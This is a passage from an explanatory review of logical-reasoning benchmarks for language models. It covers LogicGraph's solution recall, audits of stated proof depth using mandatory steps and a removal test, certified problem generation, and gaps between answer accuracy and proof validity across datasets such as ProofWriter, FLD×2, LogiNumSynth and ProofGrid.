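| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 96% | 90% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91% | 77% | 46% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, thinking | 88% | 77% | 40% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 73% | 51% | 69% |
| o3 | 58% | 51% | 18% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 36% | 13% | 25% |
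| Qwen3-235B | 30% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The ranking depends on the measure. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro do equally well at finding one proof, but Gemini 2.5 Pro found a larger share of the listed routes, by 11 percentage points. These models are from 2025, and no LogicGraph scores for their successors appear to have been published, so the 60 percent figure describes the best model of about a year ago and may well be out of date.

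When a problem has more valid proofs, finding one is easier but finding all of them is harder. From the Small to the Large tier, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose from 93 to 97 percent, while its solution recall fell from 70 to 48 percent. Gemini still found more proofs per problem in the Large tier. Small problems have at most four proofs, so 70 percent recall means at most 2.8 on average. Large problems have at least eight, so 48 percent means at least 3.9.

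Wu and colleagues describe the failures as "result-oriented". In their account, models that lack a valid chain to the conclusion invent an intermediate statement or make an unjustified inference to reach it. They base this on a classification of failed steps into comprehension errors (misreading a rule, overlooking a premise or making up a fact) and execution errors (drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow, applying a rule whose conditions aren't met or citing too few premises). Most models made few comprehension errors and many execution errors, especially invalid conclusions and missing premises.

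This contrast comes partly from the labeling method. A language model assigned the error categories, and its instructions required it to record an execution error for every failed step but made recording a comprehension error optional. If a model misreads "tall people are careful" as "careful people are tall" and reasons flawlessly from there, the labeler must still record an execution error and may not record the misreading at all. The counts can't show which error came first. An omitted citation may also be only an incomplete record of sound reasoning, as in the QwQ-32B case described earlier.

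### Why did GPT-5.1 do so badly?

GPT-5.1 found a valid proof for only 22 percent of the problems, far below o3, an older OpenAI model. Wu and colleagues class it as a "general" rather than a "reasoning-oriented" model and don't state its reasoning setting, so it may have answered with little or no extended reasoning. That matters a great deal on this task, where switching on thinking raised the success rate from 30 to 91 percent for Qwen3-235B, from 61 to 88 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and from 53 to 62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

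That explanation doesn't cover every low score in the group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which found a proof for only 12 percent of the problems, is also listed as a general model, although Juran and colleagues' use of it shows that its reasoning effort is adjustable. Format is another possible cause. The grader requires each step to follow from the premises it cites, so a model that habitually leaves out an obvious premise will fail repeatedly. GPT-5.1's precision of 10 percent fits either explanation, and telling them apart would require regrading its responses with uncited premises allowed. Until then, the 22 percent is better read as a result for one unstated configuration than as the limit of what GPT-5.1 could deduce.

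### Inability or early stopping?

A model that lists three of eight routes may have been unable to find the others, or it may have stopped looking. For weak models, a simpler explanation is that most of the proofs they wrote were invalid. But nine in ten of Gemini 3 Pro's proofs were valid, so invalid proofs can explain few of the routes it missed. It either wrote nothing for the rest or wrote other versions of routes it already had.

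On the wheat problem, o3 gave several solutions that all used the same route, while Gemini 3 Pro found three of the four routes, one from each family. The prompt doesn't explain that "distinct" refers to the premises. A model could reasonably count two orderings of the same premises as distinct proofs, but LogicGraph gives no extra recall for the second.

The family scores are also ambiguous. On the Large problems, Gemini 3 Pro reached 75 percent of the families but only 48 percent of the routes, so many of the missing routes were variants of proofs it had found. The model may have stopped before adding these variants, or they may have been hard to derive, since the part that differs can be long. In one Medium problem, the routes within a single family take between 5 and 13 steps.

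One way to separate the two explanations is to block the preferred answer and see whether the model produces another. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) does this with puzzles that have two to six solutions. In the symbolic version, each of five items takes a different one of five values, and the text lists excluded combinations. When asked 32 times for any valid solution, each of the six open-weight models repeatedly favoured one solution. In three models examined closely, the rarest solution to a six-solution puzzle appeared in 4 to 10 percent of replies. When added facts ruled out every other solution, the models produced the rare one 95 to 100 percent of the time.

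The models could therefore find the rare solutions. Adding facts also makes a puzzle easier, but a milder test, which only asked for a different solution, supports the same conclusion. After two turns, four models had covered 56 to 75 percent of the solution sets.

These results make early stopping plausible for LogicGraph too, but the tasks differ. Hou and Tang's models had to produce only one answer, so they could stop at a preferred one, whereas LogicGraph's prompt asks for all the routes. Finding a new assignment of values is also different from finding a new proof. The equivalent experiment would delete a premise, such as R1 in the theory about Ana, from a route the model has found, and ask again. If the model then found the proof through "calm", an inability to derive that proof would not explain why the model omitted it earlier.

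Producing a complete list may be difficult in itself, even when each item is easy. When Hou and Tang asked models to list all solutions and then choose one at random, the variety of answers rose by more than 20 points for two models and fell by 10 for a third. One of the two models that improved also gave valid answers 20.5 points less often. In *LogiConBench* (Chen, 2026), a program works out every consistent way to label a list of propositions. The best of 14 models got 34 percent exactly right on the enumerative task. By contrast, ProofWriter's step-by-step version usually listed every conclusion of a theory when a program kept prompting it until nothing new appeared. Some of the shortfall in LogicGraph could therefore come from asking for everything in one response.

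### Is listing proofs worth testing?

Someone who only wants to know whether Ana is reliable needs one proof. The others matter when premises may turn out to be false, or when someone wants to change the conclusion. In an example from Wu and colleagues, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, so a guard who wants to keep her out has to block all three routes. Similarly, when a knowledge base implies something false, engineers have to find every minimal premise set behind the error, or the error will survive the repair. Low solution recall would be a serious weakness in a model used for this work.

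Wu and colleagues go further and treat solution recall as a measure of creativity and flexibility, borrowing the psychologist J. P. Guilford's term "divergent thinking" for the ability to generate alternatives. This is harder to defend, because the premises fix LogicGraph's proof routes and a systematic search would find them all without any originality. A model could score high by searching methodically, or low because it decided three proofs were enough, so its score would be weak evidence of whether it can think of an unexpected approach to an open problem.

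Dedicated software can already list a problem's proofs when the premises are available as formulas. A language model would be more useful when the premises exist only as text, because it could translate them into formulas and leave the enumeration to a solver. Solvers have limits too, and the search did not finish on most of LogicGraph's Large problems. A practical test could give the model the same solver and score whether the final list of proofs is complete.

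## Does the stated depth say how much reasoning a problem requires?

If a generator builds a problem around a five-step proof, five steps are enough to answer the query, but fewer may also be enough. A distractor may make a shorter proof possible, or the calculus may let a solver combine the same premises in fewer steps. In many datasets, the stated difficulty of a problem is still the length of the generator's proof.

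If the running example's filler included "Patient people are reliable", the query would follow from F2 in one step, but a generator that reports the planted depth would still label the problem depth 2.

Some datasets avoid this error by defining depth as a minimum. RuleTaker and ProofWriter use the depth of the shallowest proof, and *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about relationships, uses the fewest inference steps that yield the answer. Even a correct minimum doesn't show whether a solver has to take any particular step, because a problem may have several equally short proofs.

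### Mandatory steps and the removal test

Juran and colleagues measure three quantities for each problem:

- the number of levels in the shallowest proof
- the number of steps in the smallest proof
- the number of mandatory steps, which are the steps that occur in every proof

"The shortest proof" could mean the one with the least depth or the one with the fewest steps. A proof's depth differs from its number of steps when it has parallel lines of reasoning. Two steps count as the same only if they share an inference rule, premises and a conclusion, so deriving "Ana is careful" from a different fact would be a different step.

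Listing every proof to see what they share would be slow, since some ProofWriter queries have thousands. A removal test finds the mandatory steps more cheaply:

1. Find any one proof of the query.
2. Forbid one of its steps, but keep all the facts and rules.
3. Run forward chaining again. If it no longer reaches the query, the forbidden step is mandatory.
4. Allow that step again, and repeat the test for each of the others.

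Testing the steps of one proof is enough, because a mandatory step occurs in every proof and therefore in this one.

In the original running example, the steps to "careful" and "reliable" are both mandatory. If a tester forbids the step to "careful", forward chaining still derives that Ana and Ben are calm, but R2 never applies to Ana. If the tester forbids the step to "reliable", no other step yields that conclusion.

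If we add the previous section's R4, "Calm and tall people are reliable", forward chaining still reaches the query through "calm" when the tester forbids either the step to "careful" or the step that uses R2. Neither step is mandatory any more. The two steps of the proof through "calm" aren't mandatory either, because the original proof doesn't use them.

| | Original theory | With R4 | With "Patient people are reliable" instead |
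|---|---|---|---|
| Levels in shallowest proof | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Steps in smallest proof | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mandatory steps | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Premises that every proof uses | F1, F2, R1, R2 | F1, F2 | F2 |

A problem with no mandatory steps can still be hard. If a query has two proofs of ten steps each and they share nothing, no step is mandatory, yet every solver has to take at least ten. Juran and colleagues therefore sort the problems without mandatory steps into four groups:

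- given: the query is already one of the given statements
- one step: the smallest proof takes a single step, but another proof avoids it
- re-routed: every proof takes at least two steps, and there is only one minimal premise set
- over-determined: every proof takes at least two steps, and there are several minimal premise sets

The theory with R4 is over-determined. The chain of implications with 42 proofs is re-routed, since all 42 use the same six premises.

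### Why extra inference rules can't make a step mandatory

The calculus determines whether a solver can prove the same conclusion by different steps. Suppose it allowed a solver to merge two rules, as language models sometimes do on PrOntoQA. In the original theory, without R4, the solver could merge R1 and R2 into "Tall and patient people are reliable" and apply this new rule to F1 and F2. This proof also has two steps, but neither is in the original proof. Allowing merges therefore reduces the number of mandatory steps from two to none, although the problem's text is unchanged.

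The change can only go in this direction. Let C be a calculus, and let C⁺ be the same calculus with some inference rules added. The argument takes three lines:

1. Every proof in C is also a proof in C⁺, because all the rules it uses are still available.
2. If a step occurs in every C⁺ proof, it therefore occurs in every C proof. A step that is mandatory in C⁺ is mandatory in C.
3. Conversely, if some C proof avoids a step, the same proof avoids it in C⁺. A step that is avoidable in C stays avoidable.

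Adding rules can't make the shallowest proof deeper or the smallest proof larger, since a solver with more rules can still use the old proofs. Juran and colleagues call this property monotonicity.

Because of monotonicity, an avoidable step stays avoidable when rules are added, but a mandatory step may become avoidable. When rules are removed, a mandatory step stays mandatory as long as the query still has a proof, but an avoidable step may become mandatory. For example, removing the merging rule again would make both of Ana's steps mandatory. If some rules are swapped for others, monotonicity doesn't guarantee that either finding still holds.

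### What the audit found

Juran and colleagues applied these measures to existing datasets, including two made up of puzzles rather than if-then rules. *ZebraLogic* (2025) contains logic-grid puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. The audit treated each cell of the grid as a separate query. Blocksworld is a set of planning problems about stacking blocks. Its steps are actions, and a mandatory step is an action that every successful plan includes.

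| Dataset (sample) | Stated depth or length | Levels in shallowest proof | Steps in smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 (300) | 5 levels | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, length 5 (400) | 5 steps | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all lengths (400) | 2.0 steps | 1.43 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic cells (400) | not stated | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
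| Blocksworld (501) | not stated | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

ProofWriter's depth label is accurate. ProofWriter defines depth by the shallowest proof, so the match between the stated depth of 5 and the measured 5.00 is only a check on the software. The count of mandatory steps, however, shows that a solver can avoid hardly any of the smallest proof. The problems are still repetitive, since the mandatory steps of the depth-5 queries come in only 42 different combinations of rule types.

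In FLD×2, the stated length and the number of mandatory steps diverge early:

| Stated length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length without "all"-to-individual steps | 0.86 | 1.97 | 2.56 | 3.29 | 4.35 |
| Steps in smallest proof | 0.86 | 1.93 | 2.56 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
| Mandatory steps | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 2.08 |

The second row leaves out the steps from a statement about "all" to one about an individual, which the audit's calculus doesn't count. With that adjustment, the smallest proof is about as long as stated for lengths up to four, though the figures for length four come from only 24 problems. Shortcuts become common only at length five, where about half the problems have one. But even at length two, only about half of the smallest proof is mandatory.

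The smallest proof of a five-step problem averages about three steps, so the figure of 2.08 doesn't mean that two steps are enough. As the previous section described, the premises of the recorded proof are the only ones that work. A model has to find all of them, but it can combine them in different orders and so skip particular intermediate conclusions. A grader that credits only the conclusions in the gold derivation would therefore mark down many valid FLD×2 proofs.

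Three groups of cells in the ZebraLogic result had no mandatory steps. Of all the cells studied, 33 percent were re-routed, 6 percent were over-determined, and 32 percent were given or took one step. Solving a whole puzzle requires every clue, but several routes usually lead to the answer for a single cell, nearly always from the same clues. A correct cell is therefore weak evidence that the model followed any particular interaction between clues, but it doesn't suggest that the model could have ignored the clues.

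#### Premises that a proof doesn't need

For some datasets, the audit compared only sets of premises, which requires a solver but no calculus. One is ProverQA, which Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*. They build each problem backward from the query, which they say makes every fact and rule contribute directly to the reasoning. Easy problems have a recorded chain of 1 to 2 steps, medium problems 3 to 5, and hard problems 6 to 9.

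The premises cited in a ProverQA chain always prove the answer, but a smaller set was also enough for 8 percent of easy problems, 30 percent of medium ones and 54 percent of hard ones. The stated difficulty is therefore least reliable for hard problems. Qi and colleagues used Prover9 while building the chains, but confirming that a step is valid doesn't show that it is necessary. The audit doesn't report how many steps the smaller premise sets would save.

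LogicGraph's largest problems have no premise that every proof needs, but they could still have a step that every proof needs. For example, the last step could combine two intermediate conclusions, each of which has two separate derivations. Every proof would then end with that step, even though every premise is replaceable.

Counting events instead of inference rules can also overstate how much reasoning a problem requires. In the Boxes dataset, each text describes someone putting objects into boxes, removing them or moving them, and then asks what one box contains. A later operation can cancel an earlier one. When five or more operations involve the box in question, the answer depends on fewer of them in 94 percent of cases.

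*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that stated depth can overstate the reasoning required in tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. A question might ask where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. It has four layers of belief, but if all four people watched the cake's last move together, that one event determines every layer. Of 120 fourth-order questions in the Hi-ToM benchmark, only three involved a different event for each layer.

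#### Problems outside the audit

The calculus that Juran and colleagues used doesn't allow temporary assumptions, so it can't represent proofs by contradiction or by cases. Because of this limit and statements of the form "there is something that…", the audit excludes 16 percent of FLD×2 problems and 35 percent of those with a stated length of five. The figure of 2.08 mandatory steps describes only the other 65 percent of the length-five problems. The excluded problems might require more steps or fewer, and the audit doesn't show which.

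Case splits also ruled out some ZebraLogic cells, and FOLIO could be studied only at the level of premises. The proof search reached its limit on 46 percent of the remaining ZebraLogic cells, so the true size of the smallest proof may be below 3.48. The count of mandatory steps is still exact, because the removal test doesn't need a list of proofs.

### Building problems in which every step is mandatory

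One way to prevent shortcuts is to give each new premise a fresh word, as LogicGraph does. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does the same in ScaleLogic, a generator of multiple-choice problems. ScaleLogic builds a separate proof for each candidate conclusion, then damages all but one of the proofs by deleting a premise or by adding or removing a "not" in it. The model has to identify the conclusion that still follows. A solver checked 1,000 problems from every configuration and found that no conclusion with a damaged proof could still be proved. The fresh words therefore seem to prevent conclusions from being proved from a different set of premises.

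They don't prevent re-routing, though. Wang and colleagues state that every conclusion has a unique derivation, but in ScaleLogic's simplest problems, which are chains of if-then rules, this holds only if the solver can't combine rules into new ones. The same is true of PrOntoQA.

Another option is to generate problems in the usual way and discard those that fail the removal test. With proofs of 30 steps, Juran and colleagues would have had to discard 95 percent of their problems in propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units. They instead prevent shortcuts while the program builds the proof:

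1. The designer requests a label and the inference rules or proof shape to use.
2. The program builds a derivation backward from the query. It refuses any step that would complete a known shortcut pattern.
3. It fills in the names and properties, adds distractors, and has a solver determine the label.
4. It runs the removal test on the finished problem and accepts the problem only if every planned step is mandatory.
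5. If a step turns out to be avoidable, the program works out which part of the proof the shortcut bypassed, adds that pattern to its list, and starts again.

One such pattern is two applications of modus ponens in a row. If the planned proof goes from "tall" to "careful" and then to "calm", a solver can use hypothetical syllogism to join the two conditionals without deriving "careful". The shortcut works whatever the statements are about, so the program needs to record it only once per calculus. For propositional logic, the list has just six patterns.

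Here is a problem that the program built, slightly reworded:

- Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then the following holds: if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

The query is "Kenji is calm". Since Grace isn't busy, Tara doesn't drink tea. Since Jonas studies law, the conditional about Tara holds. Together these give "Nora is not happy and Bob is tired". The solver extracts "Nora is not happy", which leaves "Kenji is calm" as the remaining alternative. The only minimal proof has five steps, all of them required.

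This method succeeded on 99 to 100 percent of requests for problems of 20 to 60 steps and took less than half a second per problem. It also restricts which problems a designer can generate. If the calculus includes hypothetical syllogism, no certified problem can contain the plain chain of deductions that makes up every PrOntoQA proof.

Each problem comes with a certificate, a file containing the proof, the claimed mandatory steps and premises, and the information needed to check the label. A second program, which shares no code with the generator, checks every step and repeats the removal test. In the trial with damaged countermodels described earlier, all 540 intact certificates passed, and the program also caught every altered step, every missing mandatory premise and every false claim about which steps were mandatory. The program does not check whether the inference rules are valid and,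 like the other solver checks, covers only the formulas.

### Do models fail more often when more steps are required?

Juran and colleagues gave three models 600 certified problems with between 1 and 20 mandatory steps. The table shows the accuracy on the 407 problems whose answer was "entailment" or "contradiction":

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
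| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

For gpt-oss-120b, the number of mandatory steps strongly predicted failure, and more reasoning effort helped little. When the model failed, it answered "neutral" and reported that a premise was missing, but in every error that the researchers traced by hand, the premise was in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes, so the problems are solvable as written, and 20 mandatory steps are too few to find its limit. The generator can build problems three times as long, which might be enough to find it.

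Longer proofs also need more premises, and the added text partly explains why gpt-oss struggled with them. In a statistical model that included both, the number of premises had about as strong an effect as the number of mandatory steps. But depth also mattered separately. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy fell from 58 percent at up to seven steps to 17 percent at 13 or more.

These scores can't show that it matters whether steps are mandatory. In the certified problems, the planted proof is also the smallest, so a problem with more mandatory steps always has a longer proof. In FLD×2, proof length and the number of mandatory steps can vary separately. Among FLD×2 problems of similar length, gpt-oss did better when more of the smallest proof was mandatory and worse when the solver could re-route it, which is surprising because extra routes might be expected to help. DeepSeek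 showed no clear effect either way. The most likely interpretation is that long proofs are hard for gpt-oss and that a high count of mandatory steps guarantees a long proof.

Other studies found that accuracy falls with depth. Wang and colleagues tested six models on four-option ScaleLogic problems at depths from 4 to 32. GPT-4o's accuracy was close to chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1's by depth 20, while Qwen3.5-397B's was still above chance at depth 32. Each depth had only 30 problems, so the exact depths at which models fail are uncertain.

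Newer models had trouble with the theory-of-mind questions when each layer of belief depended on a separate event. When they had to answer directly, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5 percent on first-order questions and 20.0 percent on fourth-order ones. GPT-6 Sol fell from 92 to 32.5 percent. But three of the four also did badly on fourth-order control questions that allowed a simpler route, so the number of separate events can't be the whole explanation. In a small human trial by You and colleagues, people who could not reread the stories got 41.7 percent of the fourth-order controls right and 6.7 percent of the questions without a simpler route.

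The same depth can also be harder in one logic than in another. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning and counted the training steps it needed to reach 90 percent accuracy. The number of steps grew roughly in proportion to D^1.05, where D is the depth, when the problems used only if-then rules, and to D^2.60 when they also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all". Doubling the depth roughly doubled the training needed in the simple logic and multiplied it by about six in the richer one.

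And some difficulty has nothing to do with structure. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld renames everything in the Blocksworld problems. The audit confirmed that the plans have the same lengths and the same mandatory actions as before, yet language models that predate OpenAI's o1 fell from as much as 62.6 percent to under 5 percent. FLD×2 has a milder version of this problem. At a given stated length, gpt-oss lost 20 to 40 points when the proof used a general rule, partly, it seems, because of the "something" wording described earlier. (Later sections cover the label cues that the same study uncovered and its training experiments.)

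### Does the choice of calculus decide the result?

The number of steps in a proof depends on which inference rules are allowed, so a critic could object that the audit's figures reflect the researchers' choice of rules as much as the datasets. Suppose tall people are careful, patient people are calm, and Ana is either not careful or not calm. It follows that she is either not tall or not patient. Wu and colleagues derive this form of argument, called destructive dilemma, in three steps from LogicGraph's seven basic forms. If destructive dilemma were itself a rule, the proof would take one step. A language model doesn't have to follow either set of rules and may go directly to the conclusion.

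Juran and colleagues accept that a step count depends on the calculus, but reply that, by monotonicity, any step they found avoidable in FLD×2 remains avoidable when rules are added. Removing rules can matter, since most re-routing disappears without hypothetical syllogism. But Morishita and colleagues deliberately included that rule in FLD×2, so a proof that uses it is legitimate by the dataset's own standard. When Juran and colleagues repeated the audit with FLD×2's basic rules and three of its derived ones, the average was 0.95 mandatory steps instead of 0.98. Adding contraposition as well lowered the figure for length five from 2.08 to 1.37.

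The findings about mandatory steps, including those for ProofWriter and the certified problems, depend more on the size of a step. Juran and colleagues tested this by adding rules that perform two steps at once. The average number of mandatory steps fell by about a fifth, from 11.1 to 8.7. The order of the problems changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the old and new counts, where 1 would mean an identical order. The same correlation for the depth of the shallowest proof was 0.98.

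This shows that moderately larger steps do limited damage, but it can't rule out much larger ones. A calculus could contain a rule that draws any valid conclusion in a single step, in which case no proof would need more than one. The figure of 4.7 mandatory steps for ProofWriter's depth-5 problems therefore holds for solvers that apply one rule at a time. Comparisons between problems are more reliable than the absolute numbers, and the results for gpt-oss suggest that such comparisons track difficulty for at least some models.

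The objection doesn't apply to the findings about premises, because they depend only on which statements entail which others. In any complete calculus, half of ProverQA's hard problems can be solved with fewer premises than their chains cite. LogicGraph's largest problems have no premise that every proof needs, whichever inference rules are used.

*ZebraLogic* measures a puzzle's difficulty by the average number of conflicts the solver Z3 encounters over 32 runs, where a conflict is a contradiction that forces Z3 to backtrack. This measure doesn't count proof steps, so it requires no proof calculus, but it depends on how Z3 searches. It would also be of little use for problems like Ana's. Forward chaining solves them without backtracking at any depth, so a two-step problem and a twenty-step one could both score zero.

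## Do models that answer correctly also reason correctly?

Models often answer correctly but give a derivation that a grader rejects. Strong models rarely do this on shallow problems, but it becomes common as the problems get deeper. A grader can reject a derivation for several reasons, only some of which are faults in reasoning.

### Answers hold up longer than proofs

ProofWriter supplied the most striking early example. Tafjord and colleagues trained one model to write the answer and the complete proof in one go. They also tested the iterative model described earlier, which derives one conclusion at a time. Both models trained on problems up to depth 3. On deeper problems under the open-world reading, they scored as follows:

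| Depth | All at once: answers | All at once: proofs | Iterative: answers | Iterative: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.8% | 94.5% | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 71.4% | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 98.8% | 86.4% |

At depth 5, at most 37 percent of the all-at-once model's correct answers came with a proof that matched a recorded one. Strict matching can't explain most of the gap, because an all-at-once model trained to depth 5 matched a recorded proof 91.4 percent of the time under the same rule. The weaker model had not been trained on proofs of that length, and its ability to choose one of three labels carried over to deeper problems much better than its ability to write proofs.

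An average score can hide this gap. Over the whole test set, which includes many shallow and unprovable queries, the same model scored 99.0 percent on answers and 90.2 percent on proofs. On a second test, made up of small hand-written theories about birds and electric circuits, an all-at-once model trained to depth 5 scored almost the same on answers (85.5 percent) and proofs (84.5 percent). This result is little evidence about longer derivations, because each theory comes with about 38 queries but implies only two new conclusions on average. For most queries, the correct "proof" is therefore a single given fact or the word "None".

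### Valid steps in an unhelpful direction

Saparov and He studied where models' reasoning goes wrong. They ran their 48 PrOntoQA experiments in September 2022 on GPT-3 family models. Only text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT version, did better than chance.

Most of that model's individual steps were valid. In five-step problems with invented words, 93.2 percent were strictly valid, 2.4 percent were broadly valid and 5.9 percent were invalid. These figures are approximate at best, since they add up to 101.5 percent. Saparov and He also report that 93.2 percent of steps were valid, atomic and part of the gold proof. If both 93.2 percent figures were exact, the model would never have taken a valid step away from the gold proof, but the study's main finding concerns such steps.

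Saparov and He identified the first step in each incorrect proof that departed from the gold proof or skipped a step. By far the most common was a misleading step, which is valid but goes in the wrong direction, such as deriving "Fae is a mammal" when the query is whether Fae is herbivorous. Some correct proofs also contain misleading steps, so the model could recover, but the longer it departed from the gold proof, the less likely it was to return. Smaller models' failures more often began with an invalid or skipped step.

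Saparov and He call this a failure of proof planning. Accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance when the text listed the rules in the reverse of the order the proof needed, which fits that description. The pattern remained when they sampled several responses and took the most common answer, and when they gave the model worked examples in which a search runs into a dead end and backs out.

Saparov and He treated answer accuracy as a suitable measure of reasoning because it agreed with the most lenient proof measure. That agreement is partly built in, as described earlier, and it is only between averages. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of the labels and 80 percent of the proofs right in one experiment. It may have gotten both right on the same problems. But it could also have given a right label without a valid proof on as many as 20 percent of the problems, and a valid proof with a wrong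 label on another 20 percent, and the averages would be the same.

The correlation also cannot show which proof measure is right. Labels agreed poorly with the strict measure, which could mean that good reasoning is scored as wrong under that measure or that models can reach correct labels through bad reasoning. The result supports using labels to compare experimental conditions on similar problems, but it gives much weaker support for trusting the reasoning behind any one correct answer.

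### LogiNumSynth's 29 models

In 2025, Liu and colleagues compared answers with steps for 29 models, using numerical problems. These are some of the results without worked examples in the prompt, with the answer score first and the process score (the share of gold conclusions derived in acceptable steps) second:

| Model | Easy logic, easy arithmetic | Hard logic, easy arithmetic | Hard logic, hard arithmetic |
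|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100 / 98 | 99 / 93 | 94 / 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99 / 98 | 98 / 87 | 93 / 76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98 / 90 | 90 / 44 | 68 / 31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 / 76 | 81 / 15 | 72 / 13 |
| GPT-4o | 92 / 77 | 59 / 10 | 39 / 5 |
| Phi-4 | 90 / 66 | 36 / 2 | 21 / 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 / 21 | 34 / 2 | 5 / 1 |

Harder logic widens the gap between answer accuracy and process score for every model except the weakest. On the dataset with hard logic and easy arithmetic, Qwen3-32B answered 81 percent of the problems correctly but had a process score of 15 percent. Even if all of its process credit came from problems it answered correctly, it would average only 18 percent credit on those problems. For GPT-5 mini on the hardest dataset in the table, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 84 percent.

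Some of the gap comes from real errors that didn't change the final answer, like the miscalculated value described earlier. Liu and colleagues found responses in which the model reversed the direction of a relationship, named the wrong entity or applied an irrelevant fact, but still reached the right number.

Another part of the gap between answer and process scores comes from the required summary. In the hard-logic datasets, a single step can depend on five or six rules, facts and earlier conclusions, and a model loses credit if its citation omits any of them. With three worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's process score on the easiest dataset rose from 13 to 32 percent, while its answer score rose only from 77 to 81 percent. The examples probably taught it how to write the summary more than how to solve the problem. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's process score stayed near 5 percent, and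 across all 29 models the examples had no consistent effect.

A third possible cause, which Liu and colleagues did not test, is that models copy the answer from a single rule. In the published settings for the easy-arithmetic datasets, about a third of the rules that assign a value assign a fixed number, as in "if one person visits another, the second person's calmness is 7". If such a rule settles the query, a model can find the rule that mentions calmness and copy the 7 without checking whether anyone visited anyone. With hard logic and easy arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 answered 29, 34 and 36 percent of queries correctly, all close to a third, with process scores of 1 to 2 percent. The hard-arithmetic datasets contain no fixed-number rules, and there the same models answered 16, 5 and 21 percent correctly. The lower scores fit this explanation, although harder arithmetic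 would have lowered them anyway.

The results for the two strongest models require a different explanation. When the logic became harder and the arithmetic stayed hard, DeepSeek-R1's answer score remained at 92.6 percent while its process score fell from 91.9 to 76.4 percent. GPT-5 mini's answer score rose slightly, from 92.0 to 94.4 percent, while its process score fell from 92.9 to 79.7 percent. Liu and colleagues infer that both models can handle the logic but have trouble presenting it clearly. This is plausible because a model can't consistently get the right number from a calculation several levels deep unless most of the calculation is right.

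The contrast between answer accuracy and process scores is less convincing on the extreme dataset, with depths of 7 to 10, where answer accuracy also falls. GPT-5 mini got 54.8 percent of these answers right with a process score of 23.2 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 got 38.5 percent right with a process score of 12.3 percent.

### Planning and execution

In ProofGrid, every conclusion follows from its premises, and the model only has to prove it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou distinguish the skill of finding an argument from that of writing it out as a formal proof. Their two checkers, one strict and one tolerant, can roughly separate these skills. If the tolerant checker accepts a proof that the strict one rejects, the argument was sound and only the notation was wrong.

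The last column below shows what share of each model's strict failures were of this kind, calculated from the rounded scores on the 400 easier problems:

| Model | Strict checker | Tolerant checker | Failures due to slips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78% | 97% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 79% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26% | 49% | 31% |
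| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 35% | 16% |

On easy problems, the best models of early 2026 made the opposite kind of error from the one seen in 2022. InstructGPT wrote valid steps but chose poorly among them. GPT-5.2 usually found a good argument and occasionally made a mistake in writing it down. Arkoudas and Batzoglou draw the same conclusion and describe the remaining weakness as one of procedural skill.

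Strong models can still plan badly. One problem gives four premises about three statements, A, B and C:

1. If B and C are both true or both false, then C is true, and either B is true or A is false.
2. If B, then A.
3. If A, then B and C.
4. If A, then B. Also, either C is false or A is true.

(Premise 3 appears here in a simpler equivalent form.) The task is to derive "A and C". The difficult part is A, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose A is false. Then B is false by premise 2, and C is false by premise 4. Since B and C agree, C is true by premise 1, which is a contradiction. So A is true, and C follows from premise 3.

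GPT-5's English outline of its proof concentrates on showing that A implies C, which is easy, and then proposes to get A from the second half of premise 4 by considering cases. It never mentions premise 1. Without that premise, the proof would fail even with tidier notation, because premises 2 to 4 are all true when A, B and C are all false.

#### Does the planning failure of 2022 persist?

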